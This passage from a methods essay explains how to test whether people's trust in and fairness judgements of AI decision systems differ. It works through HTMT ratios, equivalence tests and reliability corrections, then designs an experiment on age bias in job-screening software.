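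The experiment compared two decision-makers, not trust and fairness, and it isn't clear that answers about trust and fairness would affect each other in the same way. They could easily become more alike instead, as fairness heuristic theory would predict, and Lindermayr and colleagues expect trust to shape fairness judgements as well. Someone who has just called a program unfair may feel it would be inconsistent to say she trusts it, which would hide a gap between the two judgements. Randomising the order of the questions and checking the first answers separately would reveal either problem.

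Fairness ratings also depend on what else people know. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate hypothetical systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one example, a model trained only on the first group was 88% accurate, and one trained only on the second was 78%. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined models: one with 88% accuracy for both groups, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the difference.

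When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants didn't know how accurate they were, people preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, people tended to rate the model that kept the difference as fairer. This is odd because the model with 88% accuracy for both groups would be better for the second group and no worse for the first. Many participants came from a computer science department or data science groups and may have doubted that such a model was possible.

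The same difference between groups can seem fair or unfair depending on what people think caused it. An experiment on bias should therefore give everyone the same background information, and ask separately whether group membership affected the result and whether that was fair. Tong and colleagues randomised the order of their 28 questions, which spreads order effects evenly. But every participant saw every combination, so their ratings may partly reflect comparisons that a real patient would never make.

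### Testing whether two scales measure two things

Once trust and fairness have separate questions, researchers can check whether people judge them separately. One way is confirmatory factor analysis, which Colquitt used to separate the four kinds of fairness. If trust and fairness are distinct, a model that puts their questions in two groups should fit the answers clearly better than a model that puts them in one. Researchers can also run an exploratory factor analysis, in which the data determine the groups.

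Another test is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT. It compares correlations between questions from different scales with correlations between questions from the same scale:

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{TF}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{TT}\;\bar r_{FF}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{TF}$ is the average correlation between a trust question and a fairness question, $\bar r_{TT}$ is the average correlation among the trust questions, and $\bar r_{FF}$ is the average among the fairness questions. Suppose there are two questions of each kind. The trust questions correlate at .64 and the fairness questions at .49. The four correlations between a trust question and a fairness question are .45, .40, .42 and .41, with an average of .42. Then

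$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{.42}{\sqrt{.64 \times .49}} = \frac{.42}{.56} = .75$$

The ratio estimates how strongly trust and fairness would correlate if the questions measured them without error. A value near 1 means the questions could be treated as one scale. The ratio should usually be below .85, or below .90 for concepts that are close in meaning, so these two scales pass. If the average correlation between the trust questions and the fairness questions were .50, the ratio would be .89, which meets only the .90 cut-off. Because the ratio is an estimate, a careful study would also check that its whole confidence interval lies below the cut-off.

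Researchers often skip such checks. Vereschak and colleagues found that only 14 of 34 papers reported any statistics on how well their trust questionnaire worked. Many of those gave only Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the questions on a scale. A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing, let alone that it measures something different from another scale.

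Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on both trust and perceived bias in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, a survey of 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. They wrote their own questions about bias, citing a review of 15 earlier studies, none of which had used a validated questionnaire for people's experience of bias. The HTMT ratio for trust and perceived bias was .72, which is below the cut-off of .85 but still a strong link. Trust was more closely linked to privacy (.82).

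Amat-Lefort and colleagues planned to measure separately whether the chatbot understood feelings, shared feelings and seemed human. In the exploratory analysis, the questions about all three fell into one group, which they renamed "humanlikeness". This suggests that a distinction that is clear to researchers may not show up in people's answers.

The evidence that trust and perceived bias are distinct is a little weaker than it looks. In the exploratory stage, the researchers analysed the bias questions with those about the chatbot's other features, and the trust questions separately with those about benefits and use. The confirmatory analysis included both, but by then the researchers had dropped three bias questions, one of them to make the scales more distinct.

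The paper also describes confirming the structure on a fresh half of the sample (672 people). But the reported RMSEA, a measure of misfit, is .048, which matches the published chi-square only if the calculation used all 1,343 people, including those whose answers had shaped the scales. With 672 people, it would be about .068. That is still within the paper's limit of .08, so the structure probably holds, but the check was less independent than the paper suggests.

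The bias scale isn't ready to use in hiring either, because it covers more than the belief that a group trait influenced a decision. It asks about prejudiced assumptions concerning culture, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but also about whether a chatbot pushes a single view of wellbeing and whether it admits its limitations. A chatbot can hide its limitations from everyone equally.

Published correlations from hiring research suggest that trust and fairness would usually pass the test too. The higher of the two correlations that Kares and colleagues published was .50. If both scales had a reliability of only .7, where 1 means no measurement error, correcting for that error would raise the correlation to .50 ÷ .7, or about .71.

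But passing or failing the test doesn't settle whether trust and fairness dissociate, because a correlation across people doesn't show how their answers respond to a cue. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60% of studies of public attitudes to AI were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments. Most of this research can therefore show whether trust and fairness are correlated, but not whether a cue changes both.

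### Testing whether a cue changed one judgement more

To compare a cue's effects on trust and fairness, researchers first need to put the two ratings on a common scale, which they can do by dividing each rating by its within-group standard deviation. They then subtract each person's trust score from their fairness score and test whether the average difference is the same with and without the cue. Most of the studies described earlier left out this interaction test.

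If the cue changes fairness by $d_F$ and trust by $d_T$, in standard deviations, the standard error of $d_F - d_T$ (its typical error from chance) is about

$$SE = \sqrt{2(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

where *r* is the correlation between trust and fairness within the groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. A higher correlation makes the test more precise. Asking the same people both questions is therefore much more efficient than asking different people, as long as the questions don't affect each other.

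Researchers need a separate test to show that trust did not change. In an equivalence test, they decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, for example anything between −0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect on trust. If the whole interval lies within those limits, they can conclude that any change in trust was too small to matter. The interval is 90% because the method combines two 5% tests, one against each limit.

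The table shows three invented studies in which the cue significantly lowers perceived fairness but not trust. The assumed correlation between the two ratings is .5.

| People per group | Change in fairness | Change in trust | Difference | 90% interval for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.30 (*p* = .03) | −0.20 (*p* = .16) | 0.10 (*p* = .48) | −0.43 to 0.03 |
| 200 | −0.50 (*p* < .001) | −0.15 (*p* = .13) | 0.35 (*p* < .001) | −0.31 to 0.01 |
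| 600 | −0.50 (*p* < .001) | −0.03 (*p* = .60) | 0.47 (*p* < .001) | −0.12 to 0.06 |

All three studies could appear under the headline "bias lowers fairness but not trust", but only the third supports it, because its interval for trust lies entirely within the limits. In the first study, trust may have fallen as much as fairness or more. The second shows that fairness fell further than trust, but trust may well have fallen too.

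Small studies are especially likely to miss a change in trust. The median study in the review by Vereschak and colleagues had 48 participants. If these were split into two groups of 24, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were at least 0.8 standard deviations. If trust really dropped by half that much, the result would usually be "no significant effect".

In the loan study by Yurrita and colleagues, human oversight had almost no effect on procedural fairness (*p* = .95). With about 133 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2 standard deviations. This result would pass an equivalence test with limits of ±0.25 and just miss with limits of ±0.2. The study instead used a Bayes factor, which showed that the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. Either method is much better than treating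 a high *p*-value as proof of no effect.

Even on a common scale, trust and fairness ratings aren't perfectly comparable if one is less reliable than the other. Random error in people's answers increases the standard deviation, which makes standardised effects look smaller. Suppose a cue lowers both trust and fairness by 0.5 standard deviations. If the fairness scale has a reliability of .9 and the trust question only .6, the measured drops will be about 0.47 for fairness and 0.39 for trust. That gap comes entirely from the trust question's lower reliability. This is a risk when researchers measure fairness with seven questions and trust with one. They should use equally long scales, report the reliability of each, and check that the result holds with and without correcting for unreliability.

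The trust and fairness questions also need to be about the same thing. Kares and colleagues asked about the fairness of a list but about trust in whoever had made it, and this mismatch may create a gap. The same problem arises when the fairness question nearly repeats the cue and the trust question is more general.

### A study that could show a gap

Suppose researchers want to know whether job applicants still trust a screening program after learning that it is biased against them. They could recruit job seekers aged 50 or over and offer them a well-paid day of customer support work. This gives participants something to lose, which most experiments on trust lack. The session would run in this order:

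1. Applicants read how the program works and answer its questions. A random half then rate their trust in it and the fairness of its procedure.
2. They learn whether they got the work. The researchers decide this by lottery, so that outcome favourability doesn't depend on how good an applicant is.
3. They read a short audit of the program. For half of them, it says that the program scores people over 50 lower than younger people who give the same answers. For the other half, it describes how quickly the program works. Both versions give the same figure for how well the people it selected did the job.
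4. Everyone rates trust, fairness and perceived bias, in random order.
5. They choose whether the program or a person will consider them for a second day's work, and can ask for a review of the first decision.

Afterwards, the researchers explain the lottery and the invented audits, and pay the rejected applicants as if they had got the work.

Each scale has four questions about this program and this decision, answered from 1 to 7. The trust questions are about willingness to rely on the program (for example, "I would let this program decide on my next application") and don't mention fairness or bias. Procedural and distributive fairness have separate scales. The perceived bias questions ask whether age affected the score, not whether that was wrong. Before analysing the effect of the audit, the researchers check the HTMT ratios among people who read the neutral version, because combining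 the two groups would add the effect of the audit to the correlations.

The main comparison is between trust and procedural fairness among rejected applicants. The researchers register it in advance, along with equivalence limits of 0.2 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of showing that trust stayed within those limits, if it truly didn't change, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.645+1.28)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 428$$

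people. For the same chance of detecting that fairness changed by 0.2 standard deviations more than trust, each group needs about 470, assuming a correlation of .4. With two audits and two outcomes, that makes 1,880 people, or about 2,100 recruits if the researchers have to exclude a tenth of them.

Randomising the order also makes it possible to check whether the questions affected each other. About 627 people would answer the trust questions first and another 627 the fairness questions first. Comparing only these first answers is less precise, because they come from different people, but it could still detect a gap of about 0.32 standard deviations.

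A smaller version could reject everyone, as Lau and colleagues did, and would need only 940 people after exclusions. It would still show whether trust and fairness separate after a rejection, but not whether the rejection contributed to the separation. Adding younger applicants could test whether the gap depends on whom the bias harms, but detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two age groups' gaps would take roughly four times as many people.
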